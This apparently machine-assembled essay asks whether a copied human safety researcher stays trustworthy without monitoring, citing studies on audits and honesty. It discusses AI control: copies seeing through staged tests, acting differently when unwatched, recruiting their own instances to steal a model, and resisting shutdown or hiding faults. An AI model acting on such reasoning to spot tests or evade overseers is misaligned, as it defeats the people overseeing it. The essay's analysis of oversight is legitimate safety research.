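Defenders of vetting can reply that serious betrayal is rare. Bunn and Sagan say that serious insider problems are relatively rare. Their guide describes many because they picked cases where something had gone wrong, and careers without incident rarely get written up. Abrams, despite his worries, thought an unauthorised launch of America's land-based missiles was unlikely. But he gave much of the credit to the launch procedure, which required four officers in two separate control centres to each decide to fire.

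A company could also take far more care in choosing one person to copy than any employer takes in choosing its staff. The military can't reject nearly everyone because it needs tens of thousands of people, but a company that needs only one could reject 99% of the suitable candidates. It could spend years vetting her, checking her old results against the raw data and interviewing everyone she had worked with, including people she would prefer it not to contact.

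But being strict is not enough, because drawing lots would also reject 99% of candidates and leave the rest no better than before. What matters is how much harder it is for unfit people to pass:

odds of being unfit after passing = odds before × (share of unfit who pass / share of fit who pass).

In the invented example, 90% of fit people and 20% of unfit people pass, so passing divides the odds that a person is unfit by 4.5. A stricter process that passed 1% of fit people and 0.01% of unfit people would divide those odds by 100. The chance that the chosen person was unfit would then be about one in 10,000.

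To do that well, the company would need a test that unfit people find very hard to fake. Asking for better references and a more respectable home life might have favoured Hanssen. He thought having to disclose his finances in detail would have deterred him more than any other check, but this could have exposed him only after the KGB had paid him.

The company should also be wary of volunteers. The chance to run as thousands of copies might attract people who want power, so more than 1% of the applicants could be unfit. Hanssen sought out counterintelligence work, and while still on a criminal squad in New York, he spent hours reading Soviet espionage files he had no reason to see. The company might do better to approach someone who hadn't applied.

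Finally, the guardians could continue vetting after making the copy. They could offer a bribe to thousands of fresh instances, whereas an employer probably couldn't fool the original researcher more than once. This would give them direct evidence of how she behaves as a copy. But each instance would have to believe the bribe was real, and a safety researcher who has spent twelve years designing tests like this one would be unusually hard to convince.

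## How much does good conduct depend on outside checks?

Nobody can yet offer bribes to thousands of copies, but economists have changed the checks on plenty of ordinary people and recorded what they did. We can compare the results by asking what share of bad conduct a check prevents:

share prevented = (rate without the check − rate with it) / rate without it.

If staff take money from a till on ten days a month when nobody counts it, but on only four days a month when somebody does, counting prevents 60% of the thefts. If a check prevents a share *s* of bad conduct, removing it multiplies bad conduct by 1/(1 − *s*). Removing a check that prevents half of bad conduct therefore doubles it, and removing one that prevents 98% multiplies it by 50.

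Outside checks affect people differently, so no single figure could cover everybody. Suppose that 90 of a shop's 100 employees never steal, five steal only when nobody is watching, and five steal regardless. A camera would cut the number of thieves from ten to five, a 50% reduction, but that figure doesn't describe any individual employee. The reduction is 100% for the five who steal only when unwatched, zero for the five who steal regardless, and undefined for the other 90, who wouldn't steal even without a camera. If the company copied one employee, the copy would have that employee's figure rather than the average.

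The figure also depends on how strong the temptation is and how well the check works. Some of the 90 might steal if the till held a million pounds, and some of the opportunists might keep stealing if they learned that nobody looked at the recordings.

### Roads, schools and restaurants

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The others had the usual chance of an audit, about 4%. Engineers later estimated what each road had cost by digging samples out of it, checking local prices and asking villagers about wages. Olken compared these estimates with what the villages said they had spent. On average, 27.7% of the money was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in those that expected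 one, so the audits prevented about 31% of the losses.

That figure is rough. It depends on Olken's estimate of how much sand and gravel builders lose without stealing any, which he made by building test roads. If honest losses were five percentage points higher than he estimated, the audits prevented 37% of the theft. One of his alternative analyses found a fall of only 4.8 points, which would be 17%.

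A lot of money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly bad paperwork and rarely proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly had to fear the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimated that only about 6% of the money went missing in their villages when they expected an audit. Officials also gave more of the jobs on audited projects to their relatives, and the auditors didn't look into hiring. The audits may therefore have reduced overall corruption by less than they reduced missing money.

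Schoolteachers in rural Rajasthan responded more strongly to a different check. For *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) worked with a charity whose village schools had one teacher each. In 57 schools, a pupil used a camera with a tamper-proof clock to photograph the teacher and class at the start and end of every day. During unannounced visits over 30 months, those teachers were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in 56 other schools, so the check prevented half of the absences.

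But the photographs also decided the teachers' pay. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 for each day they attended beyond the tenth, while the others earned a flat 1,000. When the researchers modelled the teachers' daily decisions, the money alone could explain the whole difference in attendance. Monitoring without pay for attendance might have done much less. The flat-rate teachers knew that they could in principle lose their jobs for repeated absence, but the charity never fired anyone during the study.

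*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied theft by waiting staff in 392 American restaurants. The restaurants' owners had bought software that searched sales records for known tricks, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash, and sent managers a weekly report. The supplier installed it at different times on its own schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. Detectable theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, perhaps because staff took time to realise what their managers could now see.

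Nearly all of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour, not from thieves leaving. In their 2013 draft, Pierce and colleagues concluded that misconduct resulted mainly from management policy rather than differences in employees' ethics. In the published 2015 version, they say more cautiously only that ethics isn't the sole cause. The caution seems right, because the software caught only blatant theft, so a waiter who switched to a subtler method would appear to have stopped stealing.

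Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) found differences like those between the imaginary shop's employees when they studied a telemarketing company whose staff phoned people to ask for charitable donations. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, 768 employees took part. They could earn more by reporting donations that nobody had promised, and the company secretly varied how many of these false reports it seemed to detect. Some employees cheated more when detection seemed to become rarer, but a substantial proportion didn't respond. Employees who thought the company treated them badly were the most likely to take advantage.

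### Auditors and diplomats

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. These auditors are closer to a senior researcher than waiters or village officials are, because they were technically trained and measured dangerous substances for a living. Factories that might pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor every year. Each auditing team had to include people with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and audit firms could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Even so, 29% of audits under this system falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit.

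The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat a random fifth of their readings. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the repeated readings.

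Some audit firms worked for both groups of factories at the same time, so Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues could compare each firm's work in one group with its work in the other. The firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. A manager who had seen only that work would have been badly misled about how the firms worked for their other clients.

Diplomats at the United Nations responded even more strongly to a check. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines in New York, and in about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. The city then began taking the diplomatic number plates off cars with several unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted an average of 978 unpaid tickets per country in the five years before the change and 11 in the three years after it, a fall of about 98% in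 the yearly rate. This wasn't a randomised experiment, but such a sudden drop is hard to explain any other way.

| Study | Bad conduct | Rate under the usual checks | Rate under the stronger check | Share prevented | Increase if the stronger check ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce and colleagues | Detectable theft per restaurant per week | about $109 | about $85 | 22% | 1.3 times |
| Olken | Missing road money | 27.7% | 19.2% | 31% | 1.4 times |
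| Duflo, Hanna and Ryan | Teachers' absence | 42% | 21% | 50% | 2 times |
| Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues | False reports of compliance | 29% | 6% | 79% | about 5 times |
| Fisman and Miguel | Unpaid parking tickets per country per year | 196 | 4 | 98% | about 50 times |

The diplomats at first faced essentially no enforcement, but the others always faced some checks. The villages had a 4% chance of an audit, for example, and restaurant managers watched their staff even before they had the software. With no checks at all, these people might have behaved worse than the third column suggests. On the other hand, economists tend to study places where they already suspect a lot of misconduct, and checks may matter less where there is little to prevent.

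### When nobody can find out

Researchers can test how much good conduct depends on outside checks by removing the checks and estimating how many people stay honest. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but if half of a large group report a six, many of them must have.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. About half were students, and the others included children, bankers and nuns. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. At that rate, in a game that paid $1 for heads and nothing for tails, about 62 people in 100 would claim heads. If nobody who tossed heads denied it, about 12 of the 50 who tossed tails would have lied.

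This is good news about human nature, but it is again an average. A group where a quarter of people always lie and the rest never do would have the same average as a group where everyone lies a quarter of the time. A copy of someone from the first group would either always lie or never lie.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why so many tell the truth. In one, a computer drew the result, so the experimenters could see afterwards whether each person had lied, but not who the person was. People lied less than when the draw was private. Together with the other experiments, this suggested that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Only the second motive needs an audience, though the audience can be an experimenter who will never learn their names. A safety researcher who works alone on a server might still care how she would look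 to anyone who read the records, but she might not if she thought nobody ever would.

In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) analyzed a wider range of experiments, 565 in all, covering 44,050 choices. Besides dice and coins, these included games in which people could mislead another player for money, and puzzles that people marked themselves. They found that honesty depended on both the person and the situation. People were more dishonest in laboratories than in field studies. About the same share of people lied about dice as about puzzles, but the lies about dice were much bigger. They also found strong signs of publication bias in nearly every measure, so the published experiments may overstate or understate how often people lie.

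The two reviews differ on whether larger rewards produce more lying. Gerlach and colleagues list the size of the reward among the things that matter, while Abeler and colleagues found hardly any effect in their narrower set of games. But no reward in the second review was worth more than about $50. Abeler and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means that a group earned what honest people would and 1 means that everybody claimed the maximum, and the average was 0.234. Each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies, but raised it by 0.003 in comparisons between groups in the same study. If we extended these trends as straight lines, everyone would become honest once the reward rose by about $47 under the first, and everyone would claim the maximum once it rose by about $255 under the second. Neither result is believable, and we can't use these data to predict what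 people would do for a million dollars.

### When checks backfire

Checking people can offend them. In 2006 Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment in which one student had 120 points and could give some to a second student, who received two points for each one given. Beforehand, the second student could require a minimum gift or leave the amount up to the first. When the minimum they could impose was five points, students gave an average of 25 if left free and 12 if the minimum was imposed. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because the students it offended still had to give a fair amount.

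Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later repeated parts of the experiment four times with 476 people. The results mostly confirmed that some people give less when somebody controls them, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of forcing selfish people to give something.

The workplace studies don't show much of this resentment either. When they were in school, the Rajasthan teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as the others. Restaurant sales rose by about 7% after the software arrived. Pierce and colleagues think that waiters who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, although some of the increase might be sales that staff had previously hidden. Still, possible harm to honest employees' morale was one reason for the telemarketing study, and a company that wants to avoid it could try to reduce the temptation to cheat instead of monitoring staff. *The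 Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes an experiment in which more than 80 call-centre workers made over 6,500 calls to donors under different pay schemes. Paying them based on their performance relative to colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but also led to a good deal of cheating and sabotage.

A safety researcher might accept a rule that everyone must get a second signature, but resent it if it applied only to her. If she did resent it, a company that copied her would copy the resentment too.

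### Having to explain a decision

A check can also help an honest person think better. If a researcher knows she will have to defend her conclusion to a sceptical colleague, she may look for objections to it herself.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that having to justify a decision helps only under particular conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to somebody whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how they reached the decision and not just how it turned out.

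The timing matters because people defend what they have already decided. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. They tended to give too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did no better than people who never had to justify theirs.

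When people know their audience's views, they often just shift their own towards them. If the safety researcher knows that the company's directors want to release a model, having to explain herself to them may make her report more agreeable but no more accurate. Nor will it give her knowledge she lacks. Someone who has never learned that tests for rare conditions produce many false alarms will probably make the same mistake with more effort. Expecting to justify themselves can even make people's judgement worse, because they sometimes try to use all the information they have, including what is irrelevant.

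A review board could reduce the researcher's motivated reasoning by telling her about the review in advance and not revealing what result it hoped for. But her careful reports would then be partly due to the board, and managers who read them could easily give her all the credit.

### Which effects go with the person

A check can improve conduct in three ways, and they differ in whether they would still work on a copy.

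- *Deterrence.* People behave better because they expect someone to find out. In Olken's study, villages that auditors visited during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have done the work.
- *Catching and correcting.* Someone else finds the mistake before it does any harm. This can work even if the person has no idea that anybody is checking. The share prevented mostly leaves it out, because the experiments counted what people did and not what others later put right.
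- *Habit.* After years of careful work under supervision, a person may stay careful without it.

Only habit is part of the person, so copying reliably preserves only habit. A copy might also be deterred for a while, because it would wake up expecting colleagues to read its code, as the researcher expected when the company saved her. But it would probably soon notice that they weren't there.

Testing how strong habits are requires removing the checks. The restaurants kept their software, so we don't know whether the waiters would have stayed honest without it. The diplomats provide better evidence, because each of them left a country with its own laws and customs for a city where they could ignore parking fines. They clearly brought their own habits, or their country's, with them. Those from countries with little corruption mostly behaved very well. Diplomats from the Scandinavian countries,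 Canada and Japan left no tickets unpaid, while those from Kuwait left about 249 each per year.

The habits also partly wore off. Fisman and Miguel followed individual diplomats and found that they left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed in New York. The rise was proportionally fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level. In one version of the analysis, this difference between countries was no longer statistically significant. Some diplomats may also have behaved well because they feared embarrassment at home, which would itself be an outside check.

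A copy that starts from a snapshot of the person and runs for one afternoon has little time to lose that person's good habits. But a copy that runs alone for a year might gradually discover how much it can get away with, as a diplomat with legal immunity might.

An invented example shows how the three effects combine. Suppose the researcher, if nobody had ever supervised her, would cut corners and let a serious flaw through in ten of every 1,000 reports. The habits she has formed at work reduce this to six, and the expectation of review reduces it to three. Her reviewers then catch two of those three, so her managers see one bad report in 1,000. A copy that works without reviewers, and knows it, would produce six, even though it is as careful and honest as she is.

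### A carefully chosen researcher

A company could try to copy someone like the 90 employees who never steal. If it succeeded, the copy wouldn't need deterrence to keep from stealing, and would lose only the colleagues who corrected the original's honest mistakes. But the original earned her good record under checks, and in the imaginary shop such a record is a poor guide to how someone would behave without them. When the camera is running, it exposes the five employees who steal regardless, and the other 95 have clean records. Five of those 95 would steal if the camera were switched off, so a manager who picks from them is slightly more likely to get an opportunist than one who picks from all 100 (5.3% compared with 5%).

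The experiments also involved much smaller temptations than an unreleased model would present. The largest, relative to people's incomes, was probably in the Indonesian road projects. A typical village received about $8,800 at a time when the median person nearby spent about $15 a month. If 27.7% of that went missing, it was about $2,400, or more than 13 years of one person's ordinary spending, although several people probably shared it. This makes it hard to believe that most people would resist a fortune as easily as they resist a dollar for falsely reporting a six. But village officials in a country with a lot of corruption aren't much like a researcher whom a company has chosen for her integrity, and she may care less about money than about whether AI goes well.

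Suppose that reviewers have checked 1,000 of her decisions thoroughly and found nothing dishonest. As a rule of thumb, the managers can be 95% confident that her rate of dishonesty under those checks is below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. If the checks reduced her dishonesty by the same proportion as the restaurants' software reduced misconduct, her rate without them would be below about 0.4%. If they reduced it by the same proportion as the threat to the diplomats' number plates did, her rate without them could be as high as 15%. The right figure for her may lie outside this range, since both estimates rely on other people who faced other temptations.

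The managers could learn more by using the method that exposed the pollution auditors, which compared the same people's work under different checks. They could tell the researcher that nobody will review some of her reports, then secretly have a colleague repeat the work. This would be deceptive, and she might not forgive them if she found out. It would also be slow. If she is dishonest in one unreviewed report in 500, they would need about 1,500 such reports for a 95% chance of catching her at least once, and few researchers write that many in a career.

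## Which checks would a deployed copy lack, and which could be rebuilt?

A few of the checks on the researcher would lapse on the first day that a copy of her ran on a rented server. Others would keep working for as long as the copy cared about them, and the company could rebuild several if it made the effort.

| Check on the researcher | Does it bind her copy? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
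| Law and punishment | Barely. Nobody can jail software, though a court can fine the company | A legal status the copy could lose, or the threat of shutdown |
| Pay and dismissal | Only if somebody pays it | Wages, or money for the researcher's family |
| Reputation | Partly, because every instance has her name | A public register of instances and what they have done |
| Colleagues who notice | Not if it works alone | Human reviewers |
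| Family and friends | Only in memory | Calls and visits, if the family agree |
| The need to sleep | Hardly at all, if each instance runs for an afternoon | A compulsory delay before anything irreversible |
| The need to enlist others | Much less, because it could turn to other instances | Steps that only a human being can carry out |

### What can you threaten a copy with?

Punishment is probably the hardest check to rebuild. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that people trust a human operator partly because she knows before she acts that institutions can damage her future if she abuses her authority. An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of prison. Engineers may retrain it or switch it off after an accident, but DeBardeleben doesn't count that as accountability, because the prospect didn't influence the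 system when it chose what to do. A court can make the company pay, but that threat can affect the software's behavior only through the company's managers.

DeBardeleben is writing about today's AI systems, most of which, he says, have no lasting concern for their own future. A perfect copy of a person would have one. It would wake up with the researcher's dread of disgrace and her wish to stay alive, so a credible threat might well deter it. The trouble is finding something to threaten it with. Someone who acts purely from self-interest will refrain from a bad act if

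*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is what she would lose and *G* is what she would gain. Suppose the researcher has 20 years of work ahead of her, or about 36,000 hours, and an instance of her copy has four hours. If working time were all that either of them could lose, *L* would be 9,000 times smaller for the copy.

A copy would also gain less from many kinds of misconduct. One that will stop running at five o'clock can't enjoy a bribe, so it has less reason than the original person to steal for money. It might still misbehave for a cause, its family or its own survival.

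An advocate of uploading (whole brain emulation), apparently the researcher Cole Wyeth, suggested in the comments on *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the guardians could punish rogue uploads by shutting them down. He had in mind uploads that could otherwise live forever, for which shutdown is a terrible threat. The same threat would deter very little if the guardians were going to delete the instance soon anyway.

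Fear of shutdown can also make a system more dangerous. DeBardeleben warns that an AI system with a strong wish to survive might resist being switched off or hide its faults, so trying to recreate punishment would mostly teach it evasion. Developers of other AI systems can try not to give them such a wish, but a copy of a person would already have it.

Some legal scholars would rather give AI systems legal rights worth keeping. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced systems a reason to cooperate with people. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that such rights needn't stop anyone from switching off a dangerous system, because the law already balances people's rights against each other and sets fair procedures for limiting them. It also warns that systems may cooperate less readily with people who treat them as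 objects to delete at will.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI system should own its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers it needs, with a right as inalienable as people's right to their own bodies. This might give a copy a reason to want the whole legal system to survive. But a court can't fine the copy by taking property that nobody is allowed to take, so ordinary wages would make a better deterrent. The company could also promise money to the researcher's family, payable only if later audits found nothing wrong. The copy would remember loving them and might behave well for their sake, but the penalty for its misconduct would then fall on innocent people.

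### Name, colleagues and home

*Truthful AI* (2021) points out that AI systems needn't care about their social standing, and may not run long enough to care about a lasting reputation. A copy of the researcher would care at first, because she does. How much it has to fear for its reputation depends on whether anyone can connect its actions with what happens later.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes two ways to make that connection. Authorities could register AI agents and revoke the registration of any that misbehaved. Other agents would then have to refuse to deal with them or risk sanctions themselves, much as people had to when medieval courts declared someone an outlaw. Or agents could inherit a collective reputation from whoever created them, so that a disgraced agent couldn't escape by making a new version of itself. A collective reputation would suit copies better,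 because deregistering one instance achieves little when the guardians can start another in its place. Distrusting every instance after one misbehaves is also more reasonable than blaming a whole family for one member's crime, because the instances all have the same dispositions.

Review by colleagues is easier to replace than most of the other checks, since the company only has to assign people to read the copy's work. DeBardeleben relies mainly on this kind of check. He proposes that whoever or whatever suggests an action should never be alone in approving and auditing it, and that controls should be tighter for actions that could do more damage or would be harder to undo. For example, a system that can change a simulation's settings and submit the job needs far more supervision than one that only summarises log files.

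Reviewers would still miss some of what office colleagues see. Someone at the next desk may notice that the researcher has stopped coming to lunch, or that she goes quiet when a certain project comes up. Reviewers who only read reports would need another way to learn about her copy's state of mind.

A copy might make a better inspector than a person because it can be reset to forget the secrets it sees. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other enforcing a treaty through teams of emulations from both sides. If the teams regularly returned to a saved state, each country could let them look at everything without worrying that they would carry its secrets home. A copy that was reset in the same way could check a company's most sensitive work.

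Family is a harder check to rebuild. Hanssen gave up spying for about four years after his wife caught him. A copy would remember the people it loves, but it wouldn't live with them, so they wouldn't be there to ask what is wrong. The company could arrange calls, but a spouse might not want to spend evenings talking to software that remembers their marriage.

Sleep is a check because it forces people to stop. If the researcher has a bad idea at six in the evening, she has to go home, and by morning she may have thought better of it. An instance that runs for only one afternoon has no overnight break in which to reconsider. The guardians can easily make up for this by requiring a day's delay and a second look before any instance does anything irreversible.

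Finally, people who want to do something very bad often need help, and the people they ask may refuse or report them. Dictators, for example, have had to worry that their soldiers would refuse to shoot. Shulman describes how a ruler could remove this obstacle by filling the army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one loyal person and replacing each copy before its loyalty changed. Shulman thinks such a force could ban weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but could also create a permanent totalitarian state. The researcher's company is a long way from this, but a copy that wanted to steal a model might find all its accomplices among its own instances. The company could restore some of this check by requiring a human to turn a physical key for the last step, since the copy would then have to persuade someone else.

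### The missing half of the record

Let *s* be a task, *a* an action, and *c* the presence (1) or absence (0) of the usual checks. Everything the managers have seen of the researcher helps them to estimate

P(*a* | *s*, *c* = 1),

the probability that she takes the action when the checks are in place. If the copy works alone, they need

P(*a* | *s*, *c* = 0).

The two probabilities may be equal, but no amount of data about supervised work can establish that. The effect of checks varies greatly between groups of people, and nobody has measured it for her.

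How serious this is depends on how the company made the copy. An emulation would still act as she would when unsupervised, even though the managers don't know what she would do. A model trained on her records might not, and this is the situation that matters most. The records contain no unsupervised work, so two models could fit them equally well and behave quite differently on a server where nobody is watching. Training would give the developers no reason to prefer the honest one.

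A copy that knows it is a copy, and that nobody can jail or shame it, is in a situation no human has experienced. It might decide that honesty matters more than ever, or that the original person's promises to the company don't bind it.

The guardians could try to hide from the copy that it is a copy by building a virtual office, with messages from imaginary colleagues and a promotion to hope for. The copy would probably go on working as the researcher does, but the deception would protect the guardians only while the copy believed it. If the copy had a 1% chance each day of seeing through the deception, the chance that it was still fooled after 100 working days would be about 37%. Once it found out, it would also know that the guardians had lied, which might well make it less cooperative than if they had told it the truth at the start.

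A more honest arrangement is to tell the copy that some of its tasks are tests, without saying which. If the guardians make the tests so realistic that a perfect copy can't tell the difference, it must fail equally often on matching real and test tasks, so the test results are also evidence about its real work.

But the test results are evidence only about how the copy behaves when it suspects somebody is watching. The guardians still won't know what it would do if it felt certain that nobody was, so they have to keep it unsure for as long as they use it. They can also test it only with temptations they can fake. They could easily make a folder of worthless files look like an unreleased model, but they would struggle to fake a convincing chance to take over the company.

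### Testing, inspecting and starting again

Shulman is more hopeful, because operators could do things to a copy that no employer can do to a person. They could give copies of one saved emulation exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe the running software directly until they clearly understood its loyalties. The results would apply to every copy started from that saved state. The copies could also agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time.

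In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon said that operators could test an emulated person, restart her from the beginning, test her again and then give her a carefully limited role. She compared this arrangement to the panopticon, a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is looking. Groups of people in such a structure might behave far more predictably than the individuals would alone. Salamon called the arrangement dystopian and said that moral objections might prevent anyone from building it.

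Direct observation is the furthest of these methods from practice. The guardians could see what every simulated neuron was doing without knowing what it meant, and nobody can read loyalty from a brain. But they would have an advantage over brain scientists, because all their subjects would start from the same brain. They could record an instance while it lied in a staged situation, then look for the same pattern in instances doing real work.

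The time limit deals with value drift, a gradual change in what somebody cares about. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each working day that something permanently turns the copy against the company. After ten years, or about 2,500 working days, the chance that this has happened is 22%. For an instance that lasts half a day, the chance is only 1 in 20,000, and even if it does turn, the guardians will delete it within hours.

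Although the time limit gives the copy's values little chance to change, it also removes most of what the copy had to lose. A long-lived copy can fear dismissal and shutdown, but its values have years to change. The guardians would have very little to threaten a short-lived copy with, so they would be relying almost entirely on its character and on their tests of its character.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed Shulman's case in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it and check them with little effort. When parts of a large system adapt to different jobs, he argues, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Resetting every copy to one saved state avoids this but erases what each copy has learned. The guardians may have no way to merge the skills of a thousand instances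 into one mind, and the version that is best on average may do each job worse than a specialist would. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so he thinks pushing loyalty much further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson was mainly attacking Shulman's claim that huge groups of like-minded copies would come to dominate the economy. A company that only wants a trustworthy safety researcher might gladly accept a less inventive one. But alignment research often depends on what someone learned from earlier failures, and the guardians would have to test a new snapshot every time they saved what an instance had learned.

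Hanson would rely on property, contracts and trade instead. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them, including their starting resources and that life would end when they could no longer pay for it. He thinks this would achieve most of what Shulman wants without special loyalty. It would also give the copies something to lose, which would in effect rebuild the outside checks that Shulman would try to do without.

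The values of a group of copies can drift even if no individual copy changes. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that cheap replication could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again, because the uploads that copied themselves most would fill the world. The same could happen on a small scale inside a company. Suppose the guardians keep two snapshots of the researcher, one saved when she was feeling stubborn and the other when she was more agreeable. They start equal numbers of each, but managers find the agreeable version easier to work with, so its numbers grow by 10% relative to the other's with every new batch. After 20 batches, 87% of the instances are agreeable, and the company has a safety team that rarely objects, although nobody intended this.

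### What this would do to the copy

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To check whether she is safe, the company repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped, and watches whether she tries to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also resets her to keep her productive, and learns that she does paperwork best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

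They count ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many of her copies and makes her suffer. It deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, locks her up and holds back her abilities. It doesn't pay her or give her a say in the rules she lives under. Much of this comes from the methods Shulman recommends. The guardians have to lie to her to learn how she behaves when she believes she is free, because a staged situation works only if she thinks it is real.

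The company might try to make up for all this with a pleasant retirement. Bradley and Saad doubt that it could, and they cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. Making amends is even harder when the guardians have already deleted the instance that suffered, because anything they give another instance comes too late for the deleted one.

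Nobody asked for Emma's consent, but the company could ask for the researcher's before copying her, and the copy would remember saying yes. This seems to remove a good part of the objection. But the researcher would consent knowing that she would go home afterwards, while the copy would stay and might within an hour regret having agreed. The guardians could let any instance withdraw, as volunteers in medical trials can, but they would then have to decide what to do with it.

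Bradley and Saad want developers to delay such systems until someone has worked out how to treat them decently, which they don't claim is impossible. Someone who doubts that software can be conscious will be less troubled, though that doubt is harder to maintain about an exact emulation of a person's brain than about a model trained on her emails.

Most of the replacements for the missing checks would make the copy's position more like a prisoner's, which would be a reason to worry even for managers who didn't care about its welfare. Wyeth acknowledges in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) that an emulation whose original forced it to work constantly for no reward might try to break out and take its life back. The managers don't know how the researcher would behave as a prisoner.

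### Would an upload stay good enough?

Wyeth nevertheless thinks that uploading, or an imitation good enough to amount to it, is the most promising way to build AI that its users can trust. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, enough to protect her if it became very powerful. He thinks some people's emulations could be almost perfectly devoted to the original's interests. He says he wouldn't exploit his own emulation and doesn't expect it to scheme against him.

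Wyeth makes exceptions for torture, and for running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. He also expects an upload to drift away from its original unless somebody prevents it. A commenter argued that a fast copy would drift quickly, since even ten years of ordinary life had changed his own values. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways they have changed, and that he feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. The commenter thought this endorsement was mostly an illusion, because people judge such changes by their new values. He suggested asking instead whether the earlier self would have approved, and gave the example of a five-year-old, who would want the adult's money spent on sweets and toys. Wyeth replied that he still wants to play with swords, as he did at five.

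The sword example doesn't settle whether the researcher's copy will still be honest with her managers, which is what they need to know. Affection for a past self would make an upload less likely to harm its original, but the copy could change her mind about the company, fully endorse the change and still be very fond of her younger self.

The exchange under *More Reactions* was about whether human values can cope with radically new situations. One commenter said they plainly can't, because people at first recoil from new things such as the phonograph or rock music and come to like them only after exposure. He concluded that a person's present judgement would be a poor guide to the strange decisions an upload might face. The upload's advocate agreed that people don't work out their values in advance, but saw this as a reason to upload the whole mind, which could judge each new situation as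 it arose. He said he would endorse the actions of a copy of himself running at ten times his speed, and that he didn't plan to start at a thousand times.

This is a good answer to proposals to write down a person's values and give the list to a machine, but it doesn't help much with the gap in the researcher's record. Her upload would make up its own mind about life without colleagues or prisons, but the managers would have to run it to find out what it had decided.

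Another commenter on Wyeth's post was more afraid of the people who own the servers. He wrote that some people enjoy having power over others and could fill private machines with emulations and do whatever they liked to them undetected. He doubted that governments would protect the emulations for long, because he thought democracies stay stable partly because their citizens could rise up, which software on a private server can't do. Wyeth found the prediction too specific to trust and expected people to put a huge amount of thought into a plan once uploading looked practical. The commenter wanted the plan first. The guardians have the same human weaknesses as the person they copied, and nearly every replacement for a lost check gives them more control over her copies.

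Roger Dearnaley, who also writes about AI alignment, thinks uploading is more dangerous than AI. In *3. Uploading*, he argues that uploads wouldn't be aligned with humanity or with each other, because humans aren't, which is why we have locks and police. Most people have a conscience but also want things for themselves, whereas an aligned agent would want only what was best for everyone else. Hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well, he says, though he allows that the people who become autocrats may be unusual. He argues that ordinary people behave tolerably because of the legal system, so uploads would need one that could catch, convict and contain them. If uploads had made themselves much smarter than other people, he thinks only an even smarter AI could do that, and someone would have to align that AI first.

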